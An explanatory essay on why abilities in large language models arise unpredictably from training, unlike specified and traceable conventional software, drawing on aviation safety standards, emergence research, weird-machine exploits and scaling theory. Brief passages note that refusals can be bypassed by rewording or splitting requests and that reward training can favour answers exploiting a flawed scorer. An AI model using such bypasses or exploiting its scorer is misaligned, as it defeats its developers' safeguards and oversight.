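# Why unpredictable capability emergence in large models differs from conventional software development

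## How software and language models come to do things

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts a very large body of text well. The finished model can translate, write software and answer exam questions in law and medicine. It may also help with tasks its developers don't want it to be able to do, such as breaking into computer systems, manipulating people or planning a biological weapon. No programmer wrote instructions for any of these abilities, and developers discover many of them only when they test the finished model. In conventional software development, programmers first decide what a program should do, then write the instructions, and they treat anything else it does as a fault.

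That difference is a practical problem for anyone judging whether a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, lists the unpredictable arrival of some new capabilities among the technical obstacles to managing AI risks. People still disagree about how unpredictable that arrival is, partly because they use "emergence" and "unpredictable" to mean several different things. One small ability, adding two three-digit numbers, is enough to distinguish most of these meanings.

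### Adding by instruction

A programmer who needs a program to add starts with a specification, a written statement of what the program must do. Here, it must return the sum of any two whole numbers from 0 to 999. The programmer then writes the function, which takes two lines in the programming language Python, `def add(a, b):` and `return a + b`. Finally, the programmer tests the function against the specification by entering 347 and 231 and confirming that it returns 578. There are only a million possible pairs, so an ordinary computer can check them all against a second, independent adder within seconds.

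The processor does the addition in a circuit that an engineer designed for that purpose. At every level, somebody chose the method before the program gave its first answer. If 347 + 231 came out as 573, somebody could find the line of code or the wire responsible. Large programs do surprise their makers, which is much of the reason engineering standards exist, but each surprise counts as a departure from something written down.

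### Adding by prediction

The developers of a language model write the structure of a neural network, which is a web of simple calculating units called neurons, and a procedure for training it. They don't write a function that adds numbers. The strengths of the connections between neurons are the network's parameters. GPT-3, a model OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start at random values. A number called the random seed determines those values and other chance elements of training, such as the order of the data.

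The network reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of one. It also reads numbers as tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) notes that "347" is a single token in Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, while some other models read it digit by digit.

Given a stretch of text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next in the training text. If the text is "347 + 231 = 578" and the network gave "578" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave "578" a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, and a lower loss is better.

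Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For each parameter, a calculation shows whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The procedure then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

It repeats this many times, each time with a new batch of text. Developers call this first stage pre-training. Addition is not one of its goals, but the text contains sums, and a network that assigns a high probability to "578" after "347 + 231 =" has a lower loss than one that assigns it a low probability.

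People use such a network by giving it a prompt, a piece of text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives a simple example of a sentence that introduces the Swahili translation of a phrase and stops where the translation should appear. A sum can be written the same way, with the answer left out.

OpenAI's researchers found out how well GPT-3 could add by testing the trained model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that they gave it 2,000 random three-digit sums, each preceded by worked examples, and accepted only exact answers. GPT-3 got about 80% right. It also got every two-digit sum right, along with about a quarter of the four-digit sums and about a tenth of the five-digit sums.

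GPT-3 could add, though less consistently than the two-line function can, and it does not seem to have simply memorised the answers. The researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit test sums and found 17. They searched for only two ways of writing each sum, so the true overlap could be larger. The model's wrong answers are better evidence against memorisation. It often failed to carry a 1, which looks like an error in a procedure rather than a gap in a memorised table. However, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments on such models, cites a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on arithmetic and how often the numbers involved occur in text.

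Models have since become much better at this. Baeumel and colleagues tested four openly available models with no special training in arithmetic, and all scored between 98.5% and 100% on three-digit sums that involve no carrying. To find out how the models did it, the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on 261 + 512 and recorded the activity of the neurons they had linked to the units digit. They then ran it on 347 + 231 and overwrote the same neurons with the recorded values. The answer changed from 578 to 573, which has the last digit of the first sum (773) and the other digits of the second. Such swaps gave the intended answer about half the time for the units digit and a third of the time for the tens digit, so the researchers had found part of the mechanism, though hardly all of it.

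Other groups describe the mechanism differently. Some find that models use a loose collection of rules of thumb, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reviews work in which models represent numbers as positions on several circles at once. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that a unified account is missing. The two-line function's method existed before it produced its first answer, whereas researchers measured the ability in language models in 2020 and were still working out the method years later.

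### Post-training

After pre-training, a model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. This post-training shapes what the model does and can also add to its abilities. It has two main forms.

One is imitation, in which developers collect examples of good answers and run the same procedure on them, with the same kind of loss. For sums, the examples might show the working column by column. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites such an experiment on eight-digit addition, in which training on written-out steps helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size.

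The other is reinforcement learning, in which nobody supplies the answer text. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a scorer rates each, and the procedure makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For sums, the scorer can be a simple program that checks the final number. For a polite letter, it may be a second model trained on people's ratings. Imitation pulls a model towards methods that someone has demonstrated, whereas reward strengthens any working that ends in 578, even if no one has demonstrated the method or it merely exploits a flaw in the scorer.

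According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and longer pre-training, but gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A forecast based only on the size of the pre-training run therefore leaves out much of what now determines a model's abilities.

### Two senses of "emergence"

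CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates two meanings of "emergence" in an explainer for policymakers. In the broad sense, an ability is emergent if it results from training and no programmer wrote it in. A new model's abilities are then "discovered, not designed". By this standard, every ability of a language model is emergent, including addition and its grasp of grammar.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) had used the word in much the same way in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, for behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone. They write that GPT-3's developers neither trained the model to do this nor expected that it would. The addition test depended on this ability, because its prompt included worked examples.

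The narrower sense concerns scale, meaning the size of a training run in parameters, data and computation. Loss falls smoothly as scale grows, and researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to this trend and extrapolate it. Scores on downstream tasks, which test a model on something other than predicting text, often change less smoothly. For these tasks, Wei and colleagues proposed the definition that most later work uses, in which an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

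Three-digit addition is a standard example of emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the scores as 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The size at which the ability emerges depends on what score counts as having it. Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where the score is still low, while OpenAI's researchers had remarked on the jump between 13 billion and 175 billion.

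The idea comes from physics. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that one cannot understand a large aggregate of particles by extrapolating from the properties of a few. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to machine learning, and Wei and colleagues adapted his description of quantitative changes in a system producing qualitative changes in behaviour.

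Krakauer and colleagues think the word "emergence" lost part of its meaning when it was applied to language models. In the science of complex systems, they argue, emergence means that a simpler description of the whole becomes available, as when an engineer uses the equations of fluid flow and ignores the molecules. It does not require a sudden jump, and a capability is not emergent just because it is surprising or was not explicitly trained. They would call most of what language models do "learning". They have a good case about the word, but developers still have to find out what the network learned.

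Public debate confuses the two senses of emergence. CSET quotes a voiceover from the American television programme *60 Minutes* claiming that some AI systems were "teaching themselves" unexpected skills, which no scientific definition of emergence has included. The science committee of the US House of Representatives made the opposite error. After a 2023 paper argued that many sudden jumps result from how researchers score the tests, the committee wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" the work of Wei and colleagues. Researchers still disagree about the jumps, but even if the critics are right and addition improves smoothly with scale, nobody programmed that ability, and the developer still learns of it by testing.

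### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A language model's score on a test depends on the prompt. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reproduces figures in which the largest GPT-3 model, with the same parameters throughout, got 34% of three-digit sums right when the prompt contained only the question and 80% when worked examples came first.

The lower figure reflects a propensity, which is what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to draw out a particular behaviour. The higher figure is evidence of a capability, which is what the model can do under some feasible prompt, set of tools or further training, whether or not it normally does it. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. It gives a lower limit on capability, because someone may later find a better prompt. For example, CSET mentions the later discovery that telling models to "think step by step" made them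 much better at mathematical tasks without further training.

With harmful abilities, the gap usually comes from post-training, which developers use to make a model decline dangerous requests. The model becomes less likely to help but does not necessarily lose the knowledge or skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get the harmful answer by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

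### Four questions inside "unpredictable"

Someone who calls a model's abilities unpredictable may have any of four questions in mind.

1. Will the ability appear at all? The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings called Word in Context when it saw a single example. Its developers suspected the network's design or the training objective, in which case more scale would not have helped.
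2. When will it appear, meaning at what scale or after which kind of further training? On Word in Context the answer turned out to be 540 billion parameters, in PaLM, a Google model without the changes of design that OpenAI's researchers had suggested. Anyone looking only at GPT-3's failure could not have told "later" from "never".
3. How strong will it be? A model that gets 80% of three-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones "can add" in a sense that would be useless to an accountant. For dangerous abilities the relevant strength is often uplift: how much better people do a task with the model than with the other means they have.
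4. Did anyone think to look? OpenAI's researchers know about GPT-3's addition because they wrote an addition test.

A good forecasting method could in principle help with the first three but not the fourth, because someone has to name an ability before anyone can measure it in small models and extrapolate. Wei and colleagues concede that researchers probably do not know all the tasks that existing models can do when prompted, let alone what future models will be able to do. This limits safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case that rests on tests of particular abilities covers only the abilities that someone thought to test.

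## What conventional software development relies on, and what changes with trained models

Engineers can check a million possible sums one by one, but they can't check every possible sequence of inputs to an aircraft's flight-control software, which reads its sensors many times a second for years. They therefore need further grounds for trusting it. Much of their trust comes from a written record that links each requirement to the code that implements it. Most of that record doesn't exist for a trained model.

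### Tracing a requirement to the code

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe judge airborne software largely by DO-178C, a standard from 2011. Suppose a manufacturer wants a horn to sound when an aircraft comes in low with its wheels up. Engineers derive the software requirements from that requirement. *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, published in Electronic Design, describes two levels of software requirements. High-level requirements state what the software should do as seen from the rest of the system, for instance "sound the horn below 800 feet unless every wheel is down and locked". Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them, such as which height sensor to read and what to do when two sensors disagree. Testers also work from the requirements, checking for example that with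 the wheels up, the horn stays silent at 810 feet and sounds at 790.

At every step, engineers record links, called traces, between requirements, code and tests, which help them catch code that nobody asked for. According to *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from the vendor Jama Software, following the traces forward confirms that every requirement has been implemented and tested, and following them backward confirms that each line of code and each test has a requirement that justifies it.

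Structural coverage measures which parts of the code run during testing. If a part never runs, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no reason to exist. It may also be dead code, which no input can reach. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* attributes dead code to errors in the algorithm or remnants of an abandoned approach, neither of which justifies the code under DO-178C. The standard does let a manufacturer deliberately keep "deactivated" code, such as an option used only in another version of the aircraft. That code needs its own requirement, and the manufacturer has to show that it can't be switched on by accident.

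NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* uses a broader definition that includes unused configuration settings and results that a program calculates and then ignores. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* recommends an engineering analysis of what the unused code does and the downsides of keeping or removing it. Unexplained code may therefore stay, but only after an engineer has worked out what it does.

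The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why engineers take care with software. The rocket's guidance software contained a routine from Ariane 4 that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The routine kept running, had to store a number too large for the space its programmers had reserved, and caused the guidance system to fail less than 40 seconds into the flight.

Many industries outside aviation work from a more general standard, IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. It grades safety functions on four levels by how much risk they must remove. At the upper two levels, it highly recommends tracing in both directions between safety requirements, design and tests. At every level except the lowest, the same edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

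### The same stages for a language model

Developers of language models do write some requirements. They set target scores on tests, and some publish long documents about how a model should behave. Those documents mostly concern propensity, such as which requests the model should decline. None lists every ability the model should have, so reviewers can't use them to identify extra abilities in the finished model. For example, "Help people with programming" is a reasonable product goal, but it doesn't specify which abilities would go beyond it.

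Design changes as well. The engineer who designs the warning horn keeps its logic separate from the radio's, so that each part has one job. The designer of a network chooses its training data, the number of layers and how they connect, but nobody assigns a layer a job such as carrying the 1 in a sum.

At the implementation stage, the program that runs a language model would do fairly well under aviation software rules. It is short, and programmers write it from a specification. It multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and an engineer could trace each line to a requirement for that arithmetic. In most designs nearly all of this code runs for every prompt, so a single prompt would exercise almost every line. But the engineer still couldn't tell from the traces or the coverage report whether the model can write a convincing fraudulent email, because that ability depends on the model's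 parameters. If somebody replaced the parameters with random numbers, the code and its traces would stay the same, but the output would turn to gibberish.

A model's abilities depend on its parameters, and nobody can write a requirement that explains an individual parameter. Developers also can't remove an ability by deleting a line of code, because a given parameter contributes to many outputs and a given ability draws on many parameters. Even for three-digit addition, Baeumel and colleagues located only part of the mechanism. Researchers can weaken an ability by adjusting parameters, but they cannot tell from the adjustment itself what else it changed, or whether a little more training would bring the ability back. Filtering the relevant text out of the training data is perhaps the closest equivalent to deletion, and developers have to do it before the ability exists.

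Testing a model therefore often serves a different purpose. A tester of the warning horn knows what should happen at 790 feet, and the test confirms it or exposes a fault. Some tests of a model work the same way, but many others, including OpenAI's arithmetic test of GPT-3, are closer to measurements, because the tester has no specification for the result.

When a conventional program fails, a programmer reproduces the failure, finds the lines responsible, corrects them and adds a test to catch the fault if it returns. When a model gives a bad answer, developers can train it on better ones, change its standing instructions or filter its output. Any of these may stop the behaviour but leave the underlying ability in place. The ability is then like deactivated code, but without proof that nothing can switch it back on.

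Change control is harder for the same reason. Before altering ten lines of the horn's code, engineers follow the traces to see which requirements and tests the change affects. Further training can alter billions of parameters slightly, and no traces show which abilities changed, so the developer has to test broadly again. Developers can still store exact copies of every version, go back to an old one, and record the data and settings they used, so they can know exactly which model they have, even if they don't know what it can do.

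### Can this product find flaws in other people's software?

A reviewer asked whether a photo editor can find flaws in other software would start with its requirements, which describe cropping, colour and file formats. The reviewer would then search the source code for components needed to find flaws, such as a disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into readable instructions, or a routine that sends another program large amounts of malformed input. The reviewer would also check whether the operating system lets the editor read other programs' files or open network connections. If none of this turns up, the reviewer can answer "no" with fair confidence. The answer would need qualifying if the editor runs plug-ins or scripts, because somebody could add a flaw-finder that way, and it would hold only until the next update.

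Suppose a company sells a language model as a writing assistant. Its requirements may not mention finding software flaws, but the model may still be able to find them, just as GPT-3 learned to add three-digit numbers without anyone making that a requirement. The code multiplies tables of numbers, as it would for any other model, so it doesn't show whether this one can find flaws. The permissions are more informative, because they show whether the model can run programs or reach the internet, and so what it could do about a flaw without human help, but they don't show whether it would recognise a flaw in code that a user pastes into the conversation.

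The remaining option is to test whether the model can find flaws in programs. An evaluator gives it programs with known flaws, mixed with sound ones to catch a model that reports flaws everywhere, and counts what it finds. If the score is low, the evaluator tries better prompts and tools, and perhaps further training. A consistently high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low one shows only that this evaluator's attempts failed. That is weaker evidence that an ability is absent than a missing component is in the photo editor.

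### How far testing can go

Tests were never enough for the most critical conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long a manufacturer would have to test a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion.

Software doesn't wear out, they point out. Its faults are present from the start, and for each input the program is either correct or incorrect by its specification. Chance enters through the inputs, because nobody knows when the one that triggers a fault will arrive. Let p be the probability that an input causes a failure, K the number of inputs per hour and t the length of the flight in hours. If p stays constant, the probability of at least one failure is

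P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

A system that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours. To keep the probability of any failure in that time (P) at one in a billion, the probability of failure on each input (p) has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, testers running one copy continuously should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. The expected wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with ten thousand. Even then, a single failure would give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

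One shortcut is to measure how quickly a program improves as testers remove bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six recorded stages. On the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the remaining bugs show up less and less often, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

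These figures apply to fast systems with extreme requirements. Butler and Finelli's own table includes a hypothetical system that receives one input a month, takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, and would need 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, takes the middle position that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

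For life-critical software, the traces and reviews support confidence that testing alone could not. They don't produce a failure rate either, and some of the reasoning behind DO-178C is unstated. NASA researchers later wrote out the argument that the standard contains or implies, in work for the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Much of this supporting evidence is missing for a language model, so developers have to rely more on tests.

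The tests are also harder to interpret. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes inputs that resemble those in service, a specification that separates right outputs from wrong ones, and a constant p. People can type anything into a language model, and some look for inputs that make it fail. Whether an answer is wrong is often a matter of judgement. The value of p can change when a developer adds a tool or trains the model further. Testing a model for rare but disastrous answers is therefore at least as hard as the problem Butler and Finelli described. Showing that a model has an ability can be much easier, because a few clear successes are enough.

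### Conventional software also surprises its makers

The strongest objection to the contrast so far is that conventional software is less predictable than it suggests. Engineers who run large networks know that components can each work properly and still produce behavior nobody wanted. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul called for research into this "emergent misbehavior" and argued that it would become more common as systems grew more complex and connected.

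One of his examples is Ethernet capture, in which one of two computers sharing a cable can keep it to itself for a while, even though both follow a rule meant to share it fairly. If both transmit at once, their messages collide, and each waits a random time before trying again. The range from which each draws that time doubles with every further collision. The computer that gets through first returns to the shortest range for its next message, while the other still draws from a longer one, so the first is likely to win again.

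Internet routing provided another case. Routers exchange information about which paths lead where, and engineers added a feature called route flap damping, which makes a router temporarily ignore a path that keeps appearing and disappearing. But when a path fails briefly, routers switch between several alternatives before settling, and neighbouring routers register these changes as repeated flapping. A single brief failure could therefore make routers ignore a working path for up to an hour.

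Telephone engineers call their version of this problem "feature interaction". Suppose a parent blocks calls from the home telephone to an expensive number. A child then calls a friend whose telephone forwards calls to that number, and the call goes through. Both features met their specifications, because the blocking feature checked only the number the child dialled and the forwarding feature forwarded calls as the friend had asked.

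Formal proof doesn't remove the difficulty. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby imagines engineers who verify every property they required of a system, which then fails because it lacks a property nobody thought to require. In a second case, they prove that components A and B together deliver one property and that A and C deliver another, but overlook that a failure in C can disturb the exchange between A and B. He notes that this is why the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

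It is debatable whether any of this should be called "emergent". Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews from a Brown University course, objects that a software author generally has a view of the whole system, so failing to foresee its behaviour is just another way of writing buggy software. Many programs do have such an author, but the internet hardly does, because its routers belong to thousands of organisations. Rushby also suspects that the word is "more glitter than substance". He attributes emergent misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements, the components or their interactions, and considers a property emergent only until somebody explains it. On that view, the surprise in conventional software is real but temporary. Once telephone engineers understand the forwarding problem, for example, they can write a rule against it.

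### Weird machines

Computer security is a harder case because a program can unexpectedly gain a whole new ability to compute. In a classic attack, a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for some text, then copies in a longer text without checking its length. The excess overwrites the address where the program was going to continue, so whoever wrote the text can choose what runs next.

Early attackers used this to run their own code. In 1997, a hacker known as Solar Designer showed that they didn't need to bring any, because the program's libraries already contained code they could use (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011, *Exploit Programming*). Others learned to chain pieces of the target's code together, so that carefully chosen input data worked like a program and the pieces worked like its instructions. Hackers called the result a "weird machine", a term that Dartmouth's *What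 are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk.

Some of the instructions come from features that work as designed. The common printing function `printf` accepts a code, `%n`, that makes it store the number of characters printed so far at an address in memory. An attacker who controls the text that sets the output format can use this code to write chosen numbers to unexpected places. A commentary in Communications of the ACM accordingly describes exploitability as endemic to the target, though people once saw it as only a programmer's error.

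Thomas Dullien formally defined the idea in 2017 in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts from the machine a programmer intends to build, with its permitted states and the steps between them. The real program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, which has vastly more states. A weird state is one that corresponds to neither an intended state nor a normal intermediate step between two of them. If an attacker can push the computer into a weird state, the program's ordinary operations act on data they were never meant to handle, and further inputs become instructions.

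Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password. He wrote it twice, once with a plain list of memory cells and once with linked lists, in which each entry records where the next one is. He allowed an attacker to flip a single bit of memory at any moment. In the linked version, the attacker can use this to steal another user's secret. He proved that the flip gives no significant advantage against the plain version, because an attacker could achieve as much without it by using at most 10,000 extra exchanges with the server. So two programs with the same specification can differ in what they let an attacker do, and nobody would notice the difference in normal use. For larger programs, he writes, the number of weird states and the computing power they offer are unknown in advance, and even experts often misjudge whether a flaw is exploitable.

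This is close to what troubles people about language models. The program has a latent ability that its makers didn't intend and can't easily measure, and an outsider discovers it by trying things.

### Departures from a plan and new competences

The usual reply is that surprises in software are mostly departures from a specification, while surprises in models are often new general abilities. Dullien's work supports the claim about software. He argues that nobody can define a flaw without considering what a flawless version would have been, and his "weird states" are defined only by comparison with an intended machine. When a language model finds a security hole in a web browser, the model's own program enters no weird state, because the processor is multiplying the right numbers in the right order.

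A weird machine gives an attacker computing power, but the attacker still has to work out how to use it and write the program, whereas a user of a sufficiently capable model may only have to make a request. This difference matters more for safety than the definition of a flaw, because it changes how much a person must know to do harm.

Still, the reply oversimplifies, because both features in the telephone example followed their specifications. The specifications, taken together, didn't capture what people wanted. Users also adapt conventional software to tasks its designer never intended, which *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2015) counts as a beneficial kind of emergence. Someone could in principle use a spreadsheet's formulas to build a tool that finds flaws in programs. The skill would come from that person, but the example shows that software's stated purpose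 never fully limited what people could do with it.

Conventional programs can also produce results their authors did not know. A fuzzer, a program that feeds other programs malformed input until one crashes, regularly finds flaws its author had never heard of. But the author knows without testing that it looks for flaws, because it was built to do that. Similarly, a chess program may play a move that surprises its programmers, but it will not turn out to have an unrelated ability, such as speaking a human language.

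Training doesn't always produce a wide range of unexpected abilities. A network that reads handwritten postcodes has learned its parameters and may fail in strange ways, but it can only output digits. Language models differ because they combine training on very varied data with an output, text, that can express almost anything, including a working program. Developers also intend some of a model's abilities. They deliberately train models to write and correct code, and a model that does this well already has some of the skills needed to find security flaws. Developers should therefore expect that ability, though they remain uncertain about how strong it will be and when it will appear.

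Readability is also a matter of degree. No single person has read all the code in a modern operating system, and Rushby cites an estimate that safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles in size every two years. But an engineer who suspects a particular routine can read it and remove it. Nobody can yet do this for most abilities of a language model, however much time they have, so this difference seems to be more than one of degree.

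### How engineering standards have adapted

Car makers ran into part of this problem before language models became common. An automatic braking system may fail to detect a pedestrian against low sunlight even though no component has broken and the code does what its programmers wrote. ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers such hazards under the heading "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers respond to known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones through road trials, simulation and unusual combinations of conditions until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they keep monitoring after release. The standard thus treats the list of requirements as incomplete, which is the situation Rushby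 describes.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, followed in January 2024. It offers guidance but imposes no requirements, and it divides AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can handle with existing safety standards. In Class II those standards don't suffice, but developers can identify additional methods that close the gap. In Class III nobody can yet identify such methods. The report also separates AI that makes safety decisions in operation from AI that only helps engineers during development, so a language model that drafts test cases poses a smaller problem than one that controls a valve. The standards bodies have since taken on a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in cars and extends the safety process to the data sets developers use.

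Aviation is moving the same way. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a proposal on AI trustworthiness for comment. It builds on the agency's concept of "learning assurance", in which developers write requirements for the training data as well as for the finished system. For a network that recognises runways, they would state which kinds of runway, weather and light the images must cover. They would then check the data against those requirements and test the trained network on separate data. This restores some of the lost traceability by linking the requirements to the data and the data to the test results, even if no one can explain the network's parameters.

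The method works because recognising a runway is a single task, done in conditions that engineers can describe. They know what the network is for, and its output has few other uses. The developer of a general-purpose language model could write equally good data requirements for French grammar or medical questions, but would still have no list of what else the model had learned from the same data.

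## Theory: why learning to predict text produces unrequested skills

Pre-training rewards a network only for predicting text, but the people who wrote that text were adding numbers, repairing programs and arguing with each other, and the text contains the results. A network that can reproduce those results predicts the text better, so it picks up other abilities as it learns to predict.

### How imitation can produce competence

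Suppose the training text includes a programming forum post with twenty lines of code that crash, and a reply that begins "The problem is on line". The next token is a number. If a network has learned only which words tend to follow others, it can spread its probability evenly over the numbers from 1 to 20, for a loss of about 3. It can do slightly better by learning that the first line is seldom to blame. To do much better, it needs parameters that calculate from the code which line is faulty. The training procedure contains no instruction to find bugs, but it strengthens any such calculation, even a poor one, that lowers the loss.

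*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a conversation between two physicists, which nobody can continue well without knowing some physics, and with the text "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so storing every answer would take far more of a network's parameters than learning a method. Negotiations, sales letters and advice columns also show which arguments people tried on whom and what the other person did next, so a model that predicts the reply benefits from some representation of what persuades people.

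This argument shows that training rewards a skill, but the model may still fail to learn it. The network may be too small, there may be too few examples, or a crude shortcut may improve predictions almost as much. GPT-3 had plenty of sums in its training text and still got most five-digit additions wrong. So the argument is a reason to expect unrequested skills in general, but it isn't enough to predict which skills will appear or when.

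### How little a skill changes the loss

When few tokens need a new skill, learning it barely changes the average loss that developers watch throughout training. Suppose the network gives a token a probability of 0.01 without the skill and 0.9 with it. The loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11, a drop of ln 90, or about 4.5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If only one token in a million needs the skill, the average loss falls by 4.5 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0000045 nats.

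A scaling law gives a sense of how small that is. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use the one that researchers fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, since a writer often has several reasonable words to choose from and no network can reliably predict which one will come next. The other two terms are the excess, which a better model can remove. Going from 100 billion training tokens to a trillion lowers the last term from about 0.34 to 0.18. That drop of 0.16 nats equals the combined effect of about 36,000 skills of the size in the example. The loss curve can't show which of them the model learned, or whether it learned any, because many slight improvements in guessing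 common words would produce the same curve.

Arora and Goyal also explain why a small fall in loss can matter a great deal. They use an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Human readers know that "they" means the councilmen, so if a network gives the two groups even odds when asked who feared violence, its entire loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, is excess. Such misunderstandings contribute to the excess loss, which is a small part of the total. A drop that is small relative to a total of about 2 nats can therefore remove a large share of what the model still gets wrong.

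### Skills learned in order of usefulness

No theory of how skills arrive has general acceptance. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, describe theoretical understanding of emergence and scaling laws as "very limited". The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues is one of the better-known attempts to explain how sudden skills could add up to a smooth loss. It makes three assumptions:

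1. What a network learns comes in separate units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact or a procedure, and the network has either learned it or it hasn't.
2. Some units lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which prediction calls on the units follows a power law, so the text needs a few of them constantly and a great many of them rarely.

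If k is a unit's place in the order, the third assumption means that the share of tokens needing that unit is proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive number α. Once the network has learned the first n units, the loss it could still remove is the sum of the reductions it would get from learning all the later ones. That sum is roughly proportional to n^−α, so it falls smoothly as n grows, even though the network learns each unit abruptly. If each unit takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the removable loss follows a scaling law in network size.

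Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. If the theory is right, a network ten times as large with that exponent learns ten times as many units, but its removable loss falls by only 17%.

A network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a unit, so a skill that helps half as often needs twice as much text. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could predict when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help with the training text. But nobody has a good way to count the tokens that a talent for finding security flaws would make easier to predict. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also infers from the theory that going over the same text repeatedly doesn't create new rare skills.

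Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task designed to satisfy its assumptions. In each of 500 puzzles, a small network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string of bits was odd or even. Some puzzles appeared much more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, and generally learned the more common ones first, while their average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it does not establish that models learn language this way.

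The evidence from language models is more mixed. On Pythia models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on many units. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size. They also tried to find the units directly by grouping tokens that pulled the parameters in similar directions. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. But they had enough compute to do this only for the smallest model, with 19 million parameters, and the power law they got from the groups was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

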